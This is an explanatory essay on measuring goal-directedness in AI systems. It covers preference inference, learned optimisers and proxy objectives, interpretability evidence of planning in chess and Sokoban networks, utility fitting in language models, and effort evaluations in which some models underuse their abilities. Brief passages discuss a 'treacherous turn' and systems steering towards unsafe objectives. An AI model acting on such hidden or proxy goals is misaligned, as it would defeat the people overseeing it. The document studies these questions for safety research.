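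The measure is trivial if the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. They avoid the problem by letting utility depend only on other things, such as where the robot is, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. But if they leave out what the system's goal actually depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change when the system's circumstances do, and calculating it may be impractical for large systems.

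*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a related measure, which is how much more likely a policy is under one way of generating policies than under another, less goal-directed way. On the 100-cell floor, we could pick a goal cell at random and let the planner fill in the table, or we could pick every entry at random. A table that leads to a goal has a probability of 1 in 100 under the first method and 1 in 2²⁰⁰ under the second. The ratio is about 2¹⁹³, which corresponds to the 193 bits we saved by naming the goal.

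### Goals and mistakes

These methods have to assume something about how a system makes mistakes. The models that MacDermott and colleagues use, for example, make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't avoid such assumptions by picking whichever combination of goal and mistakes gives the simplest explanation.

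They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into a policy, complete with biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy. Even if he knows the policy perfectly, he can always explain it in ways like these:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this policy whatever she wants.
- She wants only to do what the policy says, and she is perfectly rational.
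- She wants to avoid doing what the policy says, and she is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option by her own standards.

Each of the three explanations needs little more than a description of the policy itself. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because it has to contain enough information to produce the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that these three are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language.

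Any explanation also has a mirror image that is about equally simple. A robot that reaches the charging point by the shortest route may want to be there and plan well, or it may want to be anywhere else and plan as badly as possible. A program that looks for the lowest score is no longer than one that looks for the highest. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same feature, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly for the goal of getting it as a mouse that always runs towards it. They note that giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance could fix this.

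Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI might get someone's wishes backwards while trying to help her. Observing more of her behaviour would not prevent this. They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a normal mistake, and that people must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

In the weaker half of their argument, they claim that simplicity would favour the wrong explanation, not merely fail to exclude it. This requires the explanation people would accept to be much more complex than the degenerate ones. They only conjecture that it is, citing the complexity of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them. But a sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce an equally complex policy.

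A critic can also object that similar reasoning would undermine physics. We could explain the history of the universe by saying it began as a void and the only law of nature is a list of everything that happened next. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. The parallel gives some reason to doubt the conjecture, but it doesn't get rid of the mirror images.

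The result is a weaker objection to using goals for prediction. The sensible explanation and its mirror image give the same predictions as long as the planner stays the same. Their predictions differ if somebody improves the planner, because a robot that had been trying to avoid the charging point would then stay away from it. An engineer may be able to make that change to an AI, though not to a person, and observe what happens.

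### Simple agents without simple goals

A system can also be simple without having a simple goal. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of an agent that takes some of its actions at random. These random actions will sooner or later contradict any simple utility function the agent supposedly maximises. A utility function that fits the agent's behaviour exactly must grow more complicated the longer the agent runs, although the agent's program may be only a few lines long.

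A goal can still help predict a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a robot makes the right move for its goal 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Someone who knows the goal and the error rate needs about 0.63 bits per move to record what it does, against 2 bits for someone who treats all four moves as equally likely. Over 1,000 moves, that saves more than 1,300 bits, which is enough to offset the bits needed to describe the planner. But allowing for errors doesn't help with a robot that always moves at random, or with one that picks whichever available action comes first in the alphabet, because these robots follow short rules that have nothing to do with where they end up.

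We could make the utility function short again by letting it refer to how the robot chose its action. For example, "prefers to act alphabetically" is as short as the rule itself. Ngo answers that we would then need a similar clause for every possible way of choosing, and that it would be better to reason about the ways of choosing directly. This seems right, since a utility function that only repeats the rule is no more useful than the trivial one.

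Some defenders of utility theory accept that, without a preference for simple functions, it rules out no behaviour. They instead make the empirical claim that highly capable agents will tend to behave in ways that a simple goal explains, not just a simple rule. The alphabetical robot is no counterexample, because it isn't capable of much. But the claim is circular if we measure capability by success at a simply describable goal. We could instead measure it by how well a system does on a wide range of tasks that people set, and then test whether any one goal also predicts what the system does between tasks and in situations that nobody planned.

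Human behaviour gives some reason to predict from goals. If a friend has to get home from an unfamiliar city during a rail strike, we predict what she will do from what she wants and knows, since her habits don't cover the case. But people also follow moral rules, such as never lying, which are easier to state as rules about actions than as preferences about outcomes. In AI, a planner with a goal is a compact way to cope with more situations than anyone could list, so training might favour it. However, AlphaGo's policy network suggests that a great many stored responses can also produce a strong player. The money-pump argument doesn't show which of these to expect, because it isn't about simplicity.

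### Who chooses the language?

How simple a description is depends on the language it is written in. If a programming language has a built-in command for finding the shortest route, the planner for the 100-cell floor may take 50 bits instead of 1,000, which makes the goal a shorter description than the table. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could even invent a language in which a single 0 stands for their preferred explanation.

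The choice of programming language can change the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a translator, because a program written in one language can run in another if a translator is added to it. A translator can be very long, but its length doesn't grow with the behaviour being described. On the floor with 10,000 cells, the description by goal is about 19,000 bits shorter than the list of responses, and it would still be shorter in a language in which the planner was ten times as long. For one robot on the small floor, the choice of language determines which description is shorter. So we should choose the language before looking at the behaviour, and put little trust in a small difference in length.

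Comparing agents with devices raises a further difficulty, because a planner with a goal is itself a program that turns inputs into outputs. If any program may count as a device, every agent is also a device, and the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions for the time they take to run as well as for their length. They warn that if this penalty counts the computing time of devices but not the planning time of agents, everything may look like an agent. They accept that whether a system is an agent depends partly on the observer, including what she already knows and how much she can compute.

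This does not make the answer arbitrary. Once two people agree on a language and on how heavily to penalise computing time, they can calculate which description does better, and the result may surprise them both.

### When we know the whole mechanism

Suppose an engineer has the robot's complete program and knows everything about its surroundings. She can run the program to predict everything the robot will do, including how it will respond if somebody moves a wall. The goal can't improve on predictions that are already perfect, so if explaining a system only means predicting its exact behaviour, the goal no longer explains anything.

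Knowing a robot's goal may save work even for someone who has its program. If she uses simulation to find out whether the robot will reach its charging point from each of 10,000 cells on a floor, she has to run the program up to 10,000 times. If she can show that the robot finds a shortest route whenever a route exists, she only needs to check that the floor has no closed-off areas. Similarly, Deep Blue's opponent didn't need to read its program to expect to lose.

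The goal also captures what different mechanisms have in common. If ten robots from ten manufacturers all reach the charging point, their programs explain how each one got there. The engineer could also work out from the programs that each robot would have arrived from another cell or after a detour, but a description of the goal states this directly.

Someone who knows a system's mechanism does not automatically know its goal. In a forum discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help identify what a person wants. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. Several ways of separating a person's wishes from their mistakes could fit the same complete description of their brain, just as they can fit the same behaviour.

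With a machine, examining the mechanism may at least narrow the choice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if we could work out a neural network's algorithm, we might be able to tell which features of the world the network is aiming at, and whether it would still aim at them in new circumstances. An engineer who opened up the two robots from the grid would find a planner in one and a table of stored answers in the other, and would know before a new wall was built which robot could find its way around it.

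## Does an optimiser have to search internally, and do trained networks do so?

An influential definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". By this definition, the robot that plans its route across the grid is an optimiser and the robot that looks up stored answers is not, even if they always make the same moves. A trained network that searches in this way is a learned optimiser.

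### The bottle cap

Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to show what their definition of an optimiser excludes. The cap keeps water in very reliably, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did that. They say the same of most networks that classify images. Training searched for weights that give few errors, but the finished network just turns a picture into a label.

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan criticises definitions by effect, which say that a system optimises an objective if the objective reaches a much higher value than it would if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap meets that condition, an example for which Filan gives Abram Demski much of the credit. Filan worries that programmers might unknowingly train a system that optimises. They would want to find this out from its code before running it, so a definition that refers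 only to the system's behaviour comes too late.

Filan admits that the cap is a weak counterexample to Yudkowsky, who could answer that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser". So he adds the example of his liver, which is hard to describe simply. Without his liver he would be dead and earn nothing, so it makes his bank balance much higher, but it seems wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance. This is a good objection to counting every beneficial effect as an objective. The liver may still optimise something, since Filan himself says that it "sort of" optimises some aspects of his digestion.

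A system can also search without making any difference to the outcome. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrows a kind of example from the philosophy of responsibility, in which someone makes a decision but something else would have brought about the same result anyway. Suppose the greenhouse program compares all 1,024 settings and picks the best, and that a caretaker would have chosen the same setting if the program had crashed. The program has still searched, even though the tomatoes would have done just as well without it.

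One reader of the bottle-cap post replied that whether something is an optimiser depends only on who is looking. The reader compared optimisers to bubbles in a pan of boiling water, which are born, grow, split and die, and would look alive to us if we didn't know the physics. But if optimisation is a fact about the mechanism, learning more about the mechanism can't make it disappear. Filan answered that even if he understood every detail of a machine running UCB, a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, it would still seem to him to be running an optimisation algorithm.

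Hubinger and colleagues accept that, arguably, even a brick has a "behavioural objective", the one an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. For a brick, this may be just the trivial utility function, and they say that knowing the brick maximises it is neither interesting nor useful. Their definition avoids this problem because it depends on the objective the system uses to choose, and a brick doesn't use any.

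So Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't apply to everything, but it is still somewhat vague. For example, Flint's square-root program never calculates the quantity it minimises, only the slope of that quantity. Someone could say that the program represents its objective through the slope, or that it follows a rule and represents no objective at all. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient-based training as optimisation, so they presumably need the first, looser reading. They concede that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that refers to mechanism and avoids his counterexamples.

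### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that the definition covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. In selection, a process tries many candidates, evaluates each one and keeps the best. In control, a system acts in the world and gets some feedback along the way, but has only one chance at the whole sequence. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. He contrasts this with searching for the same target by trying point after point in space, using a device that can teleport you to any point and back.

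A missile can steer by a formula, and a common one is to turn several times as fast as the line from the missile to the target is turning. A missile that follows this rule tracks its target and corrects its course, but it never considers two courses and chooses between them. Demski isn't sure how real missiles work, but says that one like this would have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even if it had a simple model of the world and calculated how to reach a target represented in that model.

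| System | Does it represent a target? | Does it compare options? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Thermostat | Usually | No |
| Plant | Not in any obvious place | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program clearly meets the definition. Demski thinks things start to resemble agents somewhere earlier in the table. A plant has many sensors and responses, and achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings.

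Selection is also easier to measure. When a program picks one of 1,024 settings, we can compare its choice with the other 1,023. A missile takes only one path, so we have to decide what it would have done without its guidance. We had the same difficulty with water running downhill.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program plays each game only once and cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching. The search takes place in the program's model, so its results depend on how accurate the model is. A route planner with an old map may pick the best of a thousand routes and still send the driver to a closed bridge. Search programs also do some controlling, because each candidate takes time to test and a good program has to decide carefully which one to test next. Demski wonders whether "selection" and "control" name two kinds of system or two ways of analysing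 the same system, and says he remains somewhat confused about it.

### What training leaves open

Gradient descent is a clear case of selection, but the network it produces may not select at all, or may select for something other than the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. A system that aims for doors and a system that aims for red things would get the same score. They would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object.

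Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a related argument about reinforcement learning. In the usual calculation, the reward is used to calculate how much to adjust the AI after each action, although people often say that the AI tries to maximise its reward. Suppose a robot that sees litter either puts it in the bin or walks past. It uses the bin with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training adjusts. At first θ is 0, so the probability is 0.5. After each action, a simple training rule adds to θ the reward multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of that action's probability. If the robot bins the litter and gets a reward of 1, the slope is 0.5, so θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of using the bin rises to 0.62. If it walks past and gets no reward, θ stays at 0.

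The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The robot doesn't need to observe or record the reward, and the training program stops calculating it when training ends. Turner says reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the trainer gives rewards by pressing a button, but if training has strengthened only computations about litter, this doesn't give the robot a reason to press the button itself.

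Training that selects systems for getting a lot of reward need not produce systems that aim at reward. Turner points out that evolution selected organisms for reproductive fitness without producing organisms that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as red doors.

This seems enough to show that we can't infer a system's goal from its training objective. Turner's further prediction, that reward will probably not be the main thing such systems pursue, is more speculative. He says he holds his model of how these systems develop only weakly, and he thinks some people do care about reward for its own sake. In 2023 he added that the essay is about "policy gradient" methods, which adjust a policy directly, as in the litter example, without using a model of the world. According to the forum question *When is reward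 ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with him and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some chess and Go systems, for example, contain a search that programmers wrote to find moves with a good predicted result, so we know that the search has an objective.

The AI safety group Redwood Research notes that several rival theories about the motives of future AI share a justification. Some people expect AI to pursue reward, others expect a mixture of context-dependent habits, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A system with any of these motives could behave in ways that score well in training, so a high score gives us little reason to prefer one theory to another.

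### Why training might produce a search

One of the two main reasons Hubinger and colleagues give for expecting learned optimisers is that a short search procedure, like the planner on the grid, can replace a long list. A training procedure that favours simple solutions might therefore produce a general method for solving mazes even if training uses only one enormous maze.

The other is that search copes well with variety. They suppose that a system faces N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy, and that training can supply P bits of optimisation in total. It can spend these on tuning the system's response to each situation, or spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits of its own whenever the system runs. Each situation then gets

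(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000, each bit of search costs 20 bits to build, and the system has time for at most 30 bits of search. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives 100 bits for each, while the largest search gives only 40 + 30, or 70. With 100 kinds, tuning alone gives 10 bits and the search gives 4 + 30, or 34. In this example, search pays once there are more than 20 kinds of situation.

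The authors call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. Real situations overlap, so a response that training has tuned for one often works in another. Gradient descent also has to build a search procedure in small steps, most of which improve the score, and a half-built procedure may be useless. A limit on running time also favours stored answers. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then. But they thought a network that learned to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one.

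### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. They switched off the search and examined only the network, which processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. Each of the network's 15 layers has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

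The researchers took about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should have some record of the rook's later move, and the record should affect its choice.

To test this, they changed one detail of the position, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered board. They then copied the network's internal values for a single square from that run into a run on the original board. In the tenth layer, copying the values for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first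 move lands, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

They also found where the network passes information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the number that controls this transfer to zero, one of about 1.5 million of its type, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict where the third move would land from the network's internal numbers. Its accuracy was 92 per cent, against 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random numbers in place of the learned ones.

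This is good evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult positions, but not yet of search, because the researchers followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. That is closer to search, but neither study identifies an objective that the network uses to choose between sequences.

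These results also weaken the suggestion that AlphaGo's policy network relies entirely on stored responses. Like that network, the chess network plays well without a separate search program, and it does some looking ahead internally.

The network doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last one. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that look-ahead still seemed to work normally. A probe could still predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy.

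Most of the forgotten solutions involve sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play too strongly. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised its success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network failed some puzzles it had solved before.

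The training objective doesn't explain these errors, because Leela's programmers train the network to match the choices of the hand-written search, and on the forgotten puzzles that search puts an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move. The network's training probably never included such positions, and it followed a habit that works well in ordinary games instead of choosing the correct move. In these puzzles the network explores future moves, which is part of what Hubinger and colleagues describe, but its final choice doesn't follow from that exploration. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed that it determined the network's moves would mispredict its choice in every one of these puzzles.

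### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned to play by trial and error. Its designers gave it no model of the game or planning procedure.

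They say that a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts accordingly. For each square of the grid, they trained probes to read from the network's internal numbers whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When they made the network stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate, as we would expect if it were using the time to improve its plan.

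To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally takes. They altered the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as one it would never use and to mark the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random alterations of a similar size, the figures were only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

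The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Bush and colleagues give examples where the network draws an obvious route, runs into a problem and replaces it with a longer one, or reassigns a box to another target. These are individual cases, and the researchers could have seen evaluation because they were looking for it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reduce this doubt by explaining part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network keeps several grids of numbers, many of which stand for a direction. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means that a box there will move right. The network builds a plan in roughly this way:

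1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends each mark one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
3. It puts negative numbers where there is an obstacle. These spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path develop.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

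When the researchers erased what the network had stored in its 59 path grids from one step to the next, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 other grids reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path grids reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

This is search in a fairly ordinary sense, since the network develops alternatives, abandons those that fail and keeps one that works. It also represents something like an objective, because the target squares determine where the paths have to end. But in the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, paths compete square by square, and the network doesn't score each complete plan and pick the highest. It is a learned optimiser under a loose reading of the 2019 definition, but may not be under a strict one.

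### Language models

It is harder to say whether language models search. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers could partly predict later words of a text from a language model's activations at an earlier word. That work didn't focus on whether this information affects the next word the model writes, so it doesn't show that the model searches or has an objective. Jenner and colleagues also warn that their chess results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

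Many recent language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A coding assistant may draft two solutions in its notes, find a fault in one and submit the other. It has then compared options, even if the network made no such comparison while producing any single word. Whether this counts as "internal" search depends on whether we treat the notes as part of the system. That seems sensible, since an engineer who wants to know what the assistant will do has no reason to look only at the network. But she would still have to check that the comparison in the notes determined the answer, just as the chess researchers had to check whether look-ahead determined the move.

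### Could a system be dangerous without searching?

Demski thinks a system could be dangerous without searching internally. Training might produce something like a very capable thermostat or plant, which steers powerfully towards some result without comparing options. Its effects could be severely at odds with what its makers wanted. Demski rules out only that it would explicitly plan a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to have to. If he is right, a test for internal search could miss a dangerous system.

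Hubinger and colleagues partly accept the point. They say in a footnote that their ultimate worry is a system that pushes the world towards some coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system which searches will do this, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

Their best reply is that search makes a system effective in situations its training didn't cover. Unlike the robot with stored answers, a system that searches can work out a new response on the spot, even one its makers never thought of. A reader of Filan's post made a similar point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap that has its own factory and is determined to stay on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in normal use, but this one would stay on whatever anyone did to remove it.

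The Sokoban network gives this reply some support. Bush and colleagues show that it forms plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appear and disappear, although it was trained on neither. But its search had limits. Taufeeque and colleagues got their network, which was trained on 10-by-10 grids, to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the connections that extend its paths.

According to the reply, search matters because it helps a system cope with new situations, so the reply doesn't apply where a system can do harm in familiar ones. For example, a trading program with fixed rules could lose a fortune on an ordinary day. The reply also doesn't rule out a system that copes with new situations through a very large number of flexible habits instead of search. So finding that a system searches is a reason to be more cautious about it, but we can't justify relaxing that caution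 just because we haven't found a search.

This matters in practice because a search is easy to miss. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people know how to write chess programs, and so what reasoning to look for. Researchers studying Sokoban could guess that a plan would consist of directions attached to squares. Nobody has a comparable list of what a general-purpose assistant might use to plan.

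## What do behavioural tests show about the goals of current AI systems?

Even if nobody can tell whether a language model searches internally, researchers can test how it behaves. They learn something from such a test only if "this system has a goal" could turn out to be false, so they have to decide in advance what would count against it. Three such hypotheses, and the ways they could fail, are:

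| Hypothesis | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A single ranking of outcomes lies behind a model's choices | Utilities fitted to some of its choices predict the others no better than a coin toss, and many of its preferences run in circles |
| A model uses the abilities it has to do the task in its instructions | It does much worse than its abilities allow, or no better than random moves |
| Agents in an evaluation are working for a high score | They stop when they can't find an honest solution, or put their effort into things that couldn't raise the score |

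### A utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the first hypothesis on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model doesn't always give the same answer.

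To allow for this variation, they assumed that the utility of each outcome is not a fixed number but varies around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose every variance is 0.5. If a model picks the kayak over a mug 84 per cent of the time, the kayak's average utility must be 1 higher than the mug's, because Φ(1) is 0.84. If it also picks a horse over the kayak 84 per cent of the time, the horse must be 2 above the mug. The formula therefore predicts that the model will pick the horse over the mug 98 per cent of the time, although nobody has asked it to compare the two.

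The fitted function uses 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, to predict choices across all 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on choices they had not used to fit it. Its predictions became steadily more accurate as the models grew larger, and circular preferences became rarer. Choosing at random within each pair would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent.

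The first hypothesis could have failed, and it held for the largest models. However, a system can rank outcomes consistently without having a goal. A program that counted the cheerful words in each description and chose the one with more would never have circular preferences, and a utility function would predict its choices almost perfectly. Nobody would conclude that the program was trying to bring anything about. A language model might similarly be choosing by how favourably people write about things like kayaks and poverty.

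Some other tests are harder for a word-counting program to pass. In one, the models compared outcomes with gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Another test concerned outcomes that matter mainly for what they lead to. Suppose one situation leads to a promotion 70 per cent of the time and another only 20 per cent. If a promotion has a utility of 1 and no promotion has a utility of 0, the two situations should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better across 20 such scenarios. The fit was much worse when the researchers assumed unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

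The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is better evidence that the utilities guide choices, but an answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show what an agent would do if it were working in a museum and had other instructions to follow.

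### When the model may answer "no preference"

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to calculate how many lives in one country a model would exchange for a life in another. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison with different answer options, asking GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders. When they offered four options, each favouring one side strongly or slightly, GPT-4o again valued some countries' lives more than others. When they added a neutral fifth option, it chose that option for every pair.

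Researchers gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In another experiment, models chose between pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models to give reasons before rating the letters significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, including whether a letter stressed the long or the short term.

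Mazeika and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They noticed that a model sometimes picks "A" whichever outcome comes first, and argued that this is how it expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o always picked "A" when the options were a car and $3,000, but it took the money in either order when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Counting the constant "A" as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. So the effect of order doesn't show that a model has no preferences.

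But this argument makes the result about countries harder to explain. If GPT-4o were indifferent between lives in different countries and so always favoured the same position, averaging over both orders would have given every country the same score. Khan and colleagues did average over both orders, and the four-answer version still produced a ranking. This suggests that the ranking is a real regularity in GPT-4o's answers, though it disappears when a neutral answer is available. Perhaps GPT-4o has a slight preference and has learned to answer sensitive questions neutrally. Or perhaps it would treat the countries equally in practice, and the forced choice brings out associations that otherwise have no effect. A researcher could test this by asking it to plan something like a delivery of medicine to several countries, without asking whose lives matter more.

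Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put pages of computer code before the question. This is compatible with the results about neutral answers, because the altered questions still forced a choice. Khan and colleagues say that stable preferences may exist in particular circumstances, and that their work doesn't show such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid. But their test of GPT-4o shows that a utility function fitted to one answer format can fail to predict the answers in another.

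### Ability and effort

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Measures such as MacDermott and colleagues' don't separate the two, since they give a low score to a system that tries hard and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with the result its own abilities should allow:

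goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than moving at random scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent. If it measures each block once, it will judge an 8-centimetre block to be taller than a 9-centimetre one about one time in five. With nine readings of each, it will make this mistake less than one time in a hundred.

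Everitt and colleagues first measured a model's errors when its only task was to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each time adding errors of this size to the blocks' true heights and choosing the two blocks that looked tallest. The average height of these towers is the result expected if the model uses its full ability.

Suppose a model has to build a tower from two of four blocks. Two random blocks give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest give 17. If the model's measuring ability should allow an average of 16.8 but its towers average 16.2, it gains 1.2 of a possible 1.8 centimetres over random choice and scores 0.67. A model that measures less accurately, whose ability allows only 16 and whose towers average 16, scores 1 because it makes full use of its ability, even though its towers are lower.

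In a second task, a model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The fourth combined all three earlier tasks, so the model also had to measure the blocks. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025.

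Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, carried on without taking them, and built worse towers than it could have.

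The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a separate test of how far a model would go in rebuilding a tower that kept falling down. This gives some reason to think that the score measures a lasting feature of a model rather than an oddity of one task.

The models might have scored low simply because the conversation was longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this on the Gemini models by guiding them through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. The instructions also had some effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it close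 to its full ability.

A model might also have a second goal, such as keeping its answers short, which companies often encourage in training. Everitt and colleagues accept this possibility and say that they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. But if an observer can assume that a model's preference for less work has any strength she likes, she can explain any number of readings after the fact. To test whether the model has such a preference, she would have to estimate from one task how much accuracy it will give up to avoid a reading, and use that estimate to predict how many readings it takes in another.

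*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability, so it first tests what its agent can do and then changes the agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks where it had to reach one goal to reach another. But it also responded to cues that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task. This counts against the simplest hypothesis, that only the goal in the agent's instructions affects what it does.

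### Agents that studied their scorer

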